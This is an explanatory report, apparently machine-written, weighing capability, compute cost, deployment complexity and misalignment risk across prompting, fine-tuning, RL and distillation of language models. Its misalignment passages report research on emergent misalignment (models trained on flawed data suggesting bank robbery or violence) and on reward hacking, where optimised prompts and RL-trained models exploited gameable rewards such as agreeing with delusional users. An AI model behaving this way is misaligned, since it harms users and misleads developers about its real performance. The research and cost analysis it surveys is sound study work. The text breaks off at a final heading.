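# Trade-offs among capability, compute cost, deployment complexity and misalignment risk when fine-tuning, distilling and aligning models

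## What the four quantities are and how models are adapted

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's weights. Small models have under a billion weights and large ones have hundreds of billions. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training uses far less computation and trains the model to follow instructions and decline some requests.

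A team that wants a model for one narrow job, such as summarising customer conversations, usually starts with a model that has been through both stages. It adapts that model by changing its instructions or training it further, or uses it to train a smaller one. The choice affects how well the model does the job, how much computation it uses, how much work it is to run and how likely it is to behave harmfully. Published comparisons often report only one or two of these, so a method can seem to have removed a drawback when it has only replaced it with another that wasn't reported.

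### Capability

Measuring capability requires at least two kinds of score. The task score is the model's result on examples of the target task that the team kept out of training. Off-task scores cover everything else the model could do before it was adapted.

Training can improve a model at one task while making it worse at another, as an experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* shows. The company, which offers a model-training service, wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It used them to train Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. A team that measured only the first score would have missed this loss, which researchers call forgetting.

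### Training and serving compute

A team uses training compute each time it changes the model and serving compute on every request. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual approximation, in which running one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more. A model with N weights therefore needs roughly 2N operations to serve a token and 6N to train on one. For an 8-billion-weight model, serving a request of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, and training on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷. That training run uses as much compute as serving 30,000 such requests, which a busy product can receive in a day.

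Operations are the cleanest unit of compute, but the furthest from a cost in money. GPU hours measure how long the chips are busy, and multiplying them by a rental price gives the cost. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 17,920 GPU hours that Alibaba's Qwen team spent on one reinforcement learning run come to about $36,000. Operations don't convert to GPU hours at a fixed rate, because chips can do some kinds of work in parallel and others only step by step. Thinking Machines estimated that one training method used about 9 times fewer operations than its rival and closer to 18 times fewer GPU hours.

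The number of sampled answers, or rollouts, is an even worse guide to compute use. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a method that drew 90,000 rollouts with one that drew 19,200. The second used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations as the first, because each of its tokens took five times as much compute to process and its answers were longer.

Serving compute depends on how much a model writes as well as on its size. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested small models on working out which entity a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" means the planet, the element or the singer. A model either picked from ten candidates by writing a single number, or reasoned ten times, with up to 2,048 tokens each time, and took a majority vote. The extra writing brought almost no benefit when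 the training examples came from the same domain as the test, but it was decisive on unfamiliar domains.

### Deployment complexity

Deployment complexity is the engineering and upkeep a model needs in use, and it has no standard unit. Engineer hours are the obvious measure, but the number of model versions in service and the time from a reported fault to a fix are also useful and easier to collect.

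Much of the work of adapting a model is finding out whether a change helped. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) reports that improvements at the rental company came slowly because the team could not quickly tell whether an update had made things better or worse. The team responded by making its evaluation process more reliable, updating the model in smaller steps and testing the whole production pipeline.

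Prompts need maintenance even when the model's weights are never changed. When Google set a retirement date for its hosted model Gemini 2.5 Flash, a developer with 12 prompts in production ran each one on the old model and two possible replacements, then read all 36 outputs by hand. The developer's forum post, *Benchmark*, shows that even this thin test, with one output per prompt and model, was tedious. Cost figures seldom include such labour. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the prompts to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sent difficult cases to a larger model, but the reported savings cover only serving cost and exclude developer time.

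### Misalignment risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Misalignment risk is therefore the chance that a model acts against what its developers and users intend, weighted by the severity of the resulting harm. The same flaw is a larger risk in a system that can send payments than in a classifier that can only print "yes" or "no".

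Nobody can measure misalignment risk directly, so teams measure regressions, meaning safe behaviour that the model lost when it was adapted. There are two kinds of regression, and a test for one can miss the other.

**Refusal loss** is a fall in the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Testers send a list of such requests and measure the share that the model answers harmfully, called the harmful-response rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. This rate doesn't measure refusal exactly, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave small fine-tuned models 1,840 unsafe prompts. For models tuned to follow general instructions, they used one automatic judge to measure compliance and another to measure harmfulness, and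 found that the models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers.

**Emergent misalignment** occurs when a model trained on a narrow, flawed dataset or reward behaves harmfully across unrelated subjects, although nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. They gave models 44 open-ended prompts of this sort and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

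The same work provides the best evidence that missing refusals and broad misalignment are separate failures. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering every query. That model scored 7%, with the bad answers confined to a few narrow areas. If the two failures were the same, it should have scored badly across the board. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, much as the ordinary version did.

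Any further training can reduce a model's alignment somewhat, so a before-and-after score mixes this general loss with emergent misalignment. To separate them, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, train one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, and count only the difference between the two. When given the prompt "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a confrontation with a gun.

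Refusal loss causes harm when a user wants something harmful, so an internal tool with trusted users is less exposed to it. But emergent misalignment can affect anyone who asks an ordinary question.

### The routes

**Prompting** changes the model's input without changing its weights. The team writes instructions, adds worked examples or supplies relevant documents. This needs no training compute, but the model has to process the prompt with every request, so a longer prompt makes each request more expensive to serve.

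**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token in them, with the largest adjustments where the model had given the token a low probability. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, stored as two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the matrix it corrects. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. This saves a great deal of memory but much less computation, because every token still passes through the whole model.

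**Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model write its own answers and rewards it according to their scores, which may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer is weighted by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Haffoudhi and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that their small models got right some of the time.

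SFT and RL differ in whose text the model learns from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this division. Off-policy learning, such as SFT, uses text from an outside source and can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself. On-policy learning, such as RL, uses text the current model has just written, so it corrects the model in the situations it actually gets into.

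RL can carry a model a long way from where it started, so many recipes add a penalty for distance from the original. The usual measure is the **KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The order matters, since swapping the two models gives 0.51.

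**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns them by SFT. This is simple, but the student trains only on text of the teacher's quality. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it soon has to continue from text unlike what it saw in training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. This feedback is much denser than in RL, which gives one score for a whole answer, but it requires access to the teacher's token probabilities.

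The two forms commonly use KL divergence in opposite directions. Forward KL puts the teacher first in the formula, and reverse KL puts the student first. If a teacher divides its probability equally between two good answers and a student always gives the first, the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats. The forward divergence is infinite, because the student gives no probability to an answer the teacher gives half the time. Reverse KL thus lets a small student settle on one good way of answering, while forward KL pushes it to cover all of them.

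**Alignment training** uses the same methods to shape how a model behaves. Developers fine-tune on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, or collect judgements about which of two answers is better. They can train a second model to predict those judgements and use its output as the reward in RL, or adjust the original model directly so that the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. The alignment tax is the capability the model loses or the compute developers use in this training. Most models that a team would adapt have already had alignment training, and later training can undo part of it.

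### One replacement, four changes

Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, describes how Intercom, which makes customer-service software, replaced a GPT model with a fine-tuned Qwen model of 14 billion weights. Intercom had been spending $250,000 a month using the GPT model for a single summarisation task.

A swap like this sharply reduces serving cost but adds a training cost. If the team hosts the new model itself, it also takes on work that the vendor used to do. It has to rent enough chips for the busiest hour, monitor the quality of the summaries, retrain when the conversations change and decide when to move to a newer base model. The team also has more safety testing to do, because any tests the original developer ran covered the original weights, not the tuned ones.

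Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a team spends. A team with a bill of $250,000 a month could save up to $3 million a year, enough to employ several engineers. One that spends $2,500 a month could save at most $30,000 a year, and the upkeep could easily cost more than that.

Improving one of the four quantities does not always make another worse. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) reports that Airbnb's small tuned classifier matched the best hosted models on quality while answering faster and at about a hundredth of the cost. Thinking Machines repaired much of the damage to its company assistant by mixing general chat into the training data and then distilling from the original Qwen3-8B. The distillation stage raised the instruction-following score from 79% to 83% and knowledge of the documents from 36% to 41%.

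Safety can also improve alongside capability. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 58% to 73% and its harmful-response rate fell from 27% to 8%. That model started with an unusually high harmful-response rate, so it had a lot of room to improve. A 1-billion-weight Llama model tuned on the same problems rose from 10% to 36% in accuracy and from 9% to 11% in harmful responses.

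## Deciding whether to train a model at all

Training takes more work to try out and maintain than the other options, so a team should normally leave it until last. A sensible order is to write a specification and a test set, write a prompt, add worked examples to it, retrieve documents, optimise the prompt automatically, and only then change the weights. The team can stop as soon as the test scores are good enough. If the scores never get there, the remaining failures show what training would have to fix.

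### Specification and test set

The specification lists every requirement for an acceptable answer, including easily forgotten ones such as format, length, citations and when to decline. The test set contains realistic inputs, each with a correct answer or a rule for scoring answers. Without both, nobody can tell whether the later steps improved the model.

Many teams have no test set. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents into use (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps, often using other software). Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and trials of one version against another. Teams that built one typically began with a few questions and agreed answers, then added real user interactions that experts had reviewed. This could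 take months in regulated fields.

A small test set can still mislead. If a model gets 80% of 100 cases right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so an apparent gain of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

### Prompts and worked examples

A prompt can fix misunderstandings about what the team wants, but it can't reliably give the model a skill it lacks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) illustrates how much of what looks like missing skill can be misunderstanding. A DeepSeek model scored 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with a minimal prompt. A hand-written prompt added 2 points, which could have been chance, and an automatically optimised one added 5.6. The optimised prompt contained conventions for writing answers, such as giving exact values instead of decimals,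 which turned near misses into exact matches. It also told the model to print only the final answer, and average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727.

Worked examples in the prompt help when a rule is easier to show than to state. Zhou and Cheng (2026) explain in *Explore More, Validate Less* that such examples convey what inputs look like, which labels are allowed and how to set out the answer. The choice and order of examples can change the results substantially, so a team should test both. Five 400-token examples add 2,000 tokens to every request, which triples the compute for a 1,000-token request unless the server can reuse its earlier processing of the prompt.

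### Retrieval or fine-tuning for facts

Instructions and a few examples can't supply thousands of facts that the model never learned, such as the contents of a company's contracts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for each question and puts the best matches into the prompt. It is now the default for company documents, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The alternative is to train the facts into the weights, but *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts stored there are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

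Yang, Song and colleagues compared fine-tuning with RAG on events from 2024, after their models' training data ended (*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, 2026). They tested three models of about 7 billion weights on four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Further training on articles | SFT on questions and answers |
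|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval added 38 to 43 points, while further training on the text of the articles added 4 to 7. SFT scored highest, but the comparison favoured it. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same events, so the tuned models had already trained on the same material in the test's format. They also had an extra output layer that could only choose between the answer options. A team with thousands of questions and answers about a fixed body of facts might get similar results. If its documents changed every week, it would need new questions and another training run each time.

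Retrieval also has weaknesses. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 468 questions about 117 news articles. When a keyword search put the best-matching article into the prompt, the model did almost as well as when it always received the right one. When the search supplied five fragments of up to 512 tokens instead, accuracy fell sharply. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives general reasons this can happen: cutting up documents scatters the evidence, a fixed number of results may miss part of it, and the passages have to share limited space.

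Training the model on the news articles as written brought modest gains, and training it on many rewordings of each article taught it much more. Retrieval often lowered scores on unrelated standard tests more than training did, perhaps because irrelevant articles distracted the model. Retrieval is therefore worth using only when a question requires it.

Pasting the correct document into the prompt by hand can separate search failures from model failures. If the model then answers correctly, the team should fix the search. If it still fails, the problem is in how the model reads or reasons, and training might help. In either case, training on documents is a poor first response because it can cause forgetting, as it did in Thinking Machines' assistant.

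### How GEPA optimises a prompt

People improve prompts by reading failures, guessing at the cause and trying new wording. An automatic prompt optimiser has a language model repeat this process many times. One of the best known is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025).

GEPA needs a starting prompt, examples with a way to score the answers, and a budget of rollouts. The scorer can also return comments, such as an error message or a list of the rules an answer broke. GEPA keeps one group of examples for comparing prompts and uses another for feedback. After scoring the starting prompt on the comparison examples, it repeats five steps:

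1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on three feedback examples and record the model's output, the scores and any comments.
3. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on all the comparison examples.

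When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison examples. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it chooses a prompt in step 1. Suppose prompt A succeeds on comparison examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B only on example 4, and prompt C on examples 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every example and better on one. A has the best score on three examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A with 75% probability and B with 25%. An optimiser that always chose the prompt with the highest average would never build on what B got right. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's method improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the highest average.

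The prompts GEPA produces can be long. In a system that answers questions by searching twice, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice with examples. In one example, the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

### Does GEPA beat reinforcement learning?

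Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the RL method GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's full rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
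| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks, by up to 19 points, and lower on AIME-2025. The paper's claim of "up to 35×" fewer rollouts comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt. The full run, including the search after that point, used about 7 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

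The RL baseline was fairly weak. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train a rank-16 LoRA for 500 steps, with 12 answers to each of four questions per step. This barely improved scores on HotpotQA and slightly lowered them on IFBench, which suggests that the training had not got very far. They did try several settings by hand, and GEPA kept a similar lead when they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer. But they note that recent RL work uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

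Longer RL training reverses the result on other tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Agrawal co-led, again used Qwen3-8B. On predicting the output of computer code, the original model scored 22.8%, GEPA raised this to 30.2%, and RL reached 41.4%. That RL run used about 280,000 rollouts (256 a step for 1,100 steps), nearly 12 times as many as in the first comparison. On a harder version of HoVer, GEPA scored 10.1% and RL 19.7%.

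*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found a similar pattern with a larger Qwen model. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times more calls to the model than GEPA, but in two of three settings no prompt fully matched RL.

Zhou and Cheng's October 2026 paper doesn't settle the question, because it compares GEPA with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across five tasks and two models, GEPA beat the starting prompt in five of ten cases and DPO in three. GEPA again made a large gain on HotpotQA, about 9 points with a Llama model and 10 with a Qwen model, but its other results were mixed.

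The evidence therefore supports trying GEPA first because it takes little compute, but it doesn't show that GEPA generally outperforms RL, which often scores higher when it has enough rollouts. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, optimising the prompt once before RL led to about the same final scores as RL alone. Alternating between prompt optimisation and RL throughout training worked better, reaching 43.7% on the code task and 22.9% on the harder HoVer, and left the weights closer to the original model.

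### Where prompt optimisation goes wrong

A prompt optimiser targets only the requirements a team scores, and it can make the others worse. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA and two other optimisers on HotpotQA. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, while compliance with an unscored citation requirement fell by 11 to 42 points. Compliance fell because the new prompts made the model reason before answering, so many responses reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed almost all of the decline. A team should score every requirement in its specification and test under the limits it will use in production.

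Optimised prompts can also overfit, meaning they work on the training examples but fail on new ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 195 as it filled up with lessons about individual training tasks, and it transferred badly to new tasks. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), added mathematical advice raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7% but slightly lowered accuracy on separate validation problems. The final test must therefore use examples that the optimiser did not use.

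Prompt optimization sometimes fails to find an improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions about as often as human respondents did. With a budget of about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA found no prompt better than the original. Such a failure is a reason to consider training, provided the method of scoring prompts is sound.

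One clear safety advantage of prompt optimisation is that people can read what it has learned. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used rewards that a model could exploit without doing the intended job. One rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. Prompts from the optimiser GEPA usually described the exploit explicitly, while the written reasoning of RL-trained models mentioned it less consistently. Deleting the offending instructions from the prompts reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the intended job. However, the exploits were simple, and in most runs the researchers had told the optimiser to look for them, so other bad strategies may be harder to spot.

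### What teams do in practice

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often teams train models for agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Their headline figure, that 70% use models without tuning the weights, comes from the interviews, not the survey, and represents 14 of the 20 teams. Of the other six, five used SFT and one used RL, for scientific discovery. Four of the SFT teams combined their tuned models with untuned ones.

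The researchers found the 20 teams by starting with their own professional contacts, and most of the teams were in the Americas, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The study also covers only agents that had reached users, so it is weak evidence about narrow, high-volume jobs such as Intercom's summaries.

The main reason teams gave for not training a model was that they would have to pay to train again whenever the underlying model changed. They also said that SFT and RL take a lot of work to set up, and two teams found that existing models already met their needs. Running costs were often negligible next to the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. One exception was a team with so many infrastructure-maintenance requests that a hosted model would have cost too much, so it tuned a model and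 ran it on chips the company already owned.

Model upgrades can cause problems for prompts too. Some teams kept old models running because their prompts and tests depended on how those models behaved. But a prompt is easier to revise than a set of weights, and it can sometimes be reused on a new model unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Even so, only 9% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey used a prompt optimiser.

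Rising bills have since made firms more interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and tune. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects developers to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes a slower shift, with many large companies experimenting with these models but their use still far from the norm. The two accounts are compatible because developers on a gateway can switch models easily, and a large share of tokens can be a small share of spending when the tokens are cheap.

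A team can move to an open-weight model without tuning it, but the move weakens the main objection to tuning. The team can keep using its copy of the weights for as long as it likes, whereas a team that tunes a hosted model depends on the vendor, which may retire the model or, as OpenAI has done, withdraw fine-tuning.

### When training is worth considering

There are two good reasons to train a model. One is that the best available model still fails the test set after the earlier steps because it lacks skill or consistency, not facts. The other is that a large hosted model performs well enough, but the team can't afford it, needs faster answers or can't send its data to a vendor. Training might then make a smaller model good enough if prompting alone doesn't. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Kulp interviewed, sees most interest in open models from regulated businesses that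 need to keep data local, and from businesses with enough traffic and user data to start cutting costs.

Either reason is enough to investigate, but the team should go ahead only if:

- **The task is stable.** Each change to the specification may require new data and another training run.
- **It has something to learn from.** This could be good example answers, an automatic check that can score new ones, or a larger model to imitate.
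- **The benefit covers the whole cost.** That includes hosting and staff time as well as the training run. If the aim is to save money, the number of requests has to exceed the break-even volume.
- **Someone will maintain it.** The team must be able to repeat its capability and safety tests after every training run, and to train again when it changes the base model.

The last condition is the easiest to neglect, because the work comes after the tuned model has already scored well. A team that can't commit to that work is usually better off with a slightly weaker prompted model.

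## Calculating the cost of training and serving

To find out whether a tuned model would save money, a team has to compare the estimated cost of training and serving it with what a vendor would charge. For a narrow task, training compute is often the smallest item in the budget.

### Operations per token

Serving a token takes 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes 6. These figures determine how much compute every method needs. In the table, N is the number of weights in the model being trained and T is the number in the teacher. The last column gives the result for an 8-billion-weight model with a 32-billion-weight teacher.

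| Use | Operations per token | Example (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 2N | 16 |
| SFT, all weights | 6N | 48 |
| SFT with a LoRA | about 4N | 32 |
| RL | 8N | 64 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 10N | 80 |
| Off-policy distillation | 6N + 2T | 112 |
| On-policy distillation | 8N + 2T | 128 |

Training a LoRA takes about a third less compute than full fine-tuning because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights. In RL, generating each token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of weights in the model. A KL penalty adds another 2N because the original model must process the same token for comparison. If a separate model scores the answers, it adds 2 operations per token for each of its own weights. In distillation, a teacher with T weights adds 2T per token, whether it generates the text or scores the student's. A teacher four times the student's size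 therefore accounts for half the compute in on-policy distillation.

These formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in long texts. They also overcount for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, unless adjusted. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates the compute needed to distill DeepSeek-R1 into an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. It counts all 685 billion of DeepSeek-R1's weights, so the teacher accounts for 97% of the total. DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion weights per token, and counting only those reduces the whole estimate to about a twelfth.

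### From operations to GPU hours

A GPU's specification gives its peak speed, which real jobs never reach. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves:

GPU hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100, a widely rented data-centre GPU, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Wani and colleagues cite 38–43% utilisation in training Meta's Llama 3.1. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

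Suppose a team has 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on them three times. The run processes 15 million tokens and requires 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which take half an hour on one H100. If the software is less efficient and reaches only 20% of the GPU's peak speed, the run takes an hour.

The same arithmetic applies to much larger jobs. At 38% utilisation, Wani and colleagues estimate 1.26 million H100 hours to pre-train Qwen3-8B, 1,053 to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model with three passes over 10 billion tokens, and 622 for the DeepSeek distillation. They conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary model of the same size, but that comparison leaves out the student's earlier pre-training. A team that downloads a pre-trained model is choosing between distillation and fine-tuning, and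 in this example fine-tuning needed more GPU hours only because it processed 50 times as many tokens.

Utilisation is much lower when a model writes text than when it trains. During training, the GPU can process all the tokens of an example at once. When the model writes, the GPU has to finish each token before starting the next, and it reads all the weights from memory each time. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 210 tokens a second for a single user. That uses about 0.3% of its peak computing speed.

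Servers raise GPU utilisation by batching, which means processing many requests together so that each read of the weights produces a token for every request. With 100 simultaneous requests, utilisation could in principle reach about a third. In practice it is lower, because the GPU must also store and read a record of each request's earlier tokens.

RL takes longer than you would expect from its operation count, mainly because generating rollouts is slow. For example, if an 8-billion-weight model generates 24,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each at 5% GPU utilisation and trains on them at 40%, generation takes 2.1 GPU hours and training takes 0.8. Generation therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the time but a quarter of the operations.

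### From GPU hours to money

Rental prices for the same GPU vary widely. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A price comparison by Spheron (2026), which also rents out GPUs, lists about $6.88 an hour at Amazon's cloud service in October and $12.29 at Microsoft's in July.

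The cheapest seller also depends on the GPU. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour and the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller GPU that can serve modest models, at $1.80. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the same GPUs at $2.73 and $2.19 from another provider, Massed Compute. Nebius also rents H100s from $0.79 an hour if it can take them back at any time. That suits a training run that regularly saves its progress, but not a product that must always be available.

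The half-hour fine-tuning run costs $1.37 at $2.74 an hour. Vendors' examples are also cheap. Fireworks AI trained a LoRA for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort news summaries into four categories for about $2, and Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17* (2026) shows how to tune another 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Large RL runs cost more. Alibaba's 17,920 GPU hours would cost about $49,000 at $2.74 per GPU hour and $220,000 at Microsoft's July price. A team rarely gets the settings right the first time, so it should multiply the cost of one run by the number of runs it expects to make.

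Buying a GPU makes sense only if it will be busy for a long time. Spheron puts the price of an H100 at $25,000–35,000, excluding the server. At $30,000, the GPU costs as much as 15 months of continuous rental at $2.74 an hour, before electricity and maintenance.

### Costs that are not compute

Data preparation can cost thousands of times more than a short training run. If a person spends two minutes checking each of the 5,000 examples, the job takes about 167 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that costs about $8,300, compared with $1.37 for the training run.

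Much of the work in fine-tuning comes before training. Lease End, a company that helps drivers buy their leased cars, built a classifier to sort customer conversations into six categories. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the team collected conversations, had a language model label them, checked the labels by hand and set some examples aside for testing before it fine-tuned the model.

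Every new model version takes staff time to evaluate. Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day* that bugs at Airbnb could persist until the next release because retraining took weeks. Most of the difficulty came from the surrounding infrastructure, not model quality. A team without that infrastructure has to build it or work more slowly.

Engineers' pay is often the largest item. Jobmeerkat's *Principal Machine Learning Engineer- LLM Fine-tuning and Optimization* (2026) reproduces an Airbnb advertisement offering $292,000–365,000 a year, or roughly $27,000 a month. The post is senior and the company pays well, but the figure excludes benefits and other overheads. Employing such an engineer for three months and checking 5,000 examples costs about $90,000. A project budget of $100,000 is therefore realistic even when the training compute costs less than $100.

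### Break-even volume

A vendor charges for each token, so a hosted model's cost rises in proportion to traffic. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At $2.19 an hour, or about $1,600 a month, a GPU that handles one request a minute costs 3.7 cents per request. At 1,000 requests a minute, the cost falls to 0.0037 cents per request.

The break-even volume is the point at which the two options cost the same:

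break-even requests per month = fixed monthly cost / (hosted price per request − own extra cost per request)

Until the GPU is full, an extra request costs almost nothing, so the last term is close to zero. If the hosted model charges 0.2 cents a request and the GPU costs $1,600 a month, the break-even volume is 800,000 requests a month, or about 18 a minute. Once the GPU is full, the team has to rent another, which adds $1,600 a month.

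### Airbnb's benchmark

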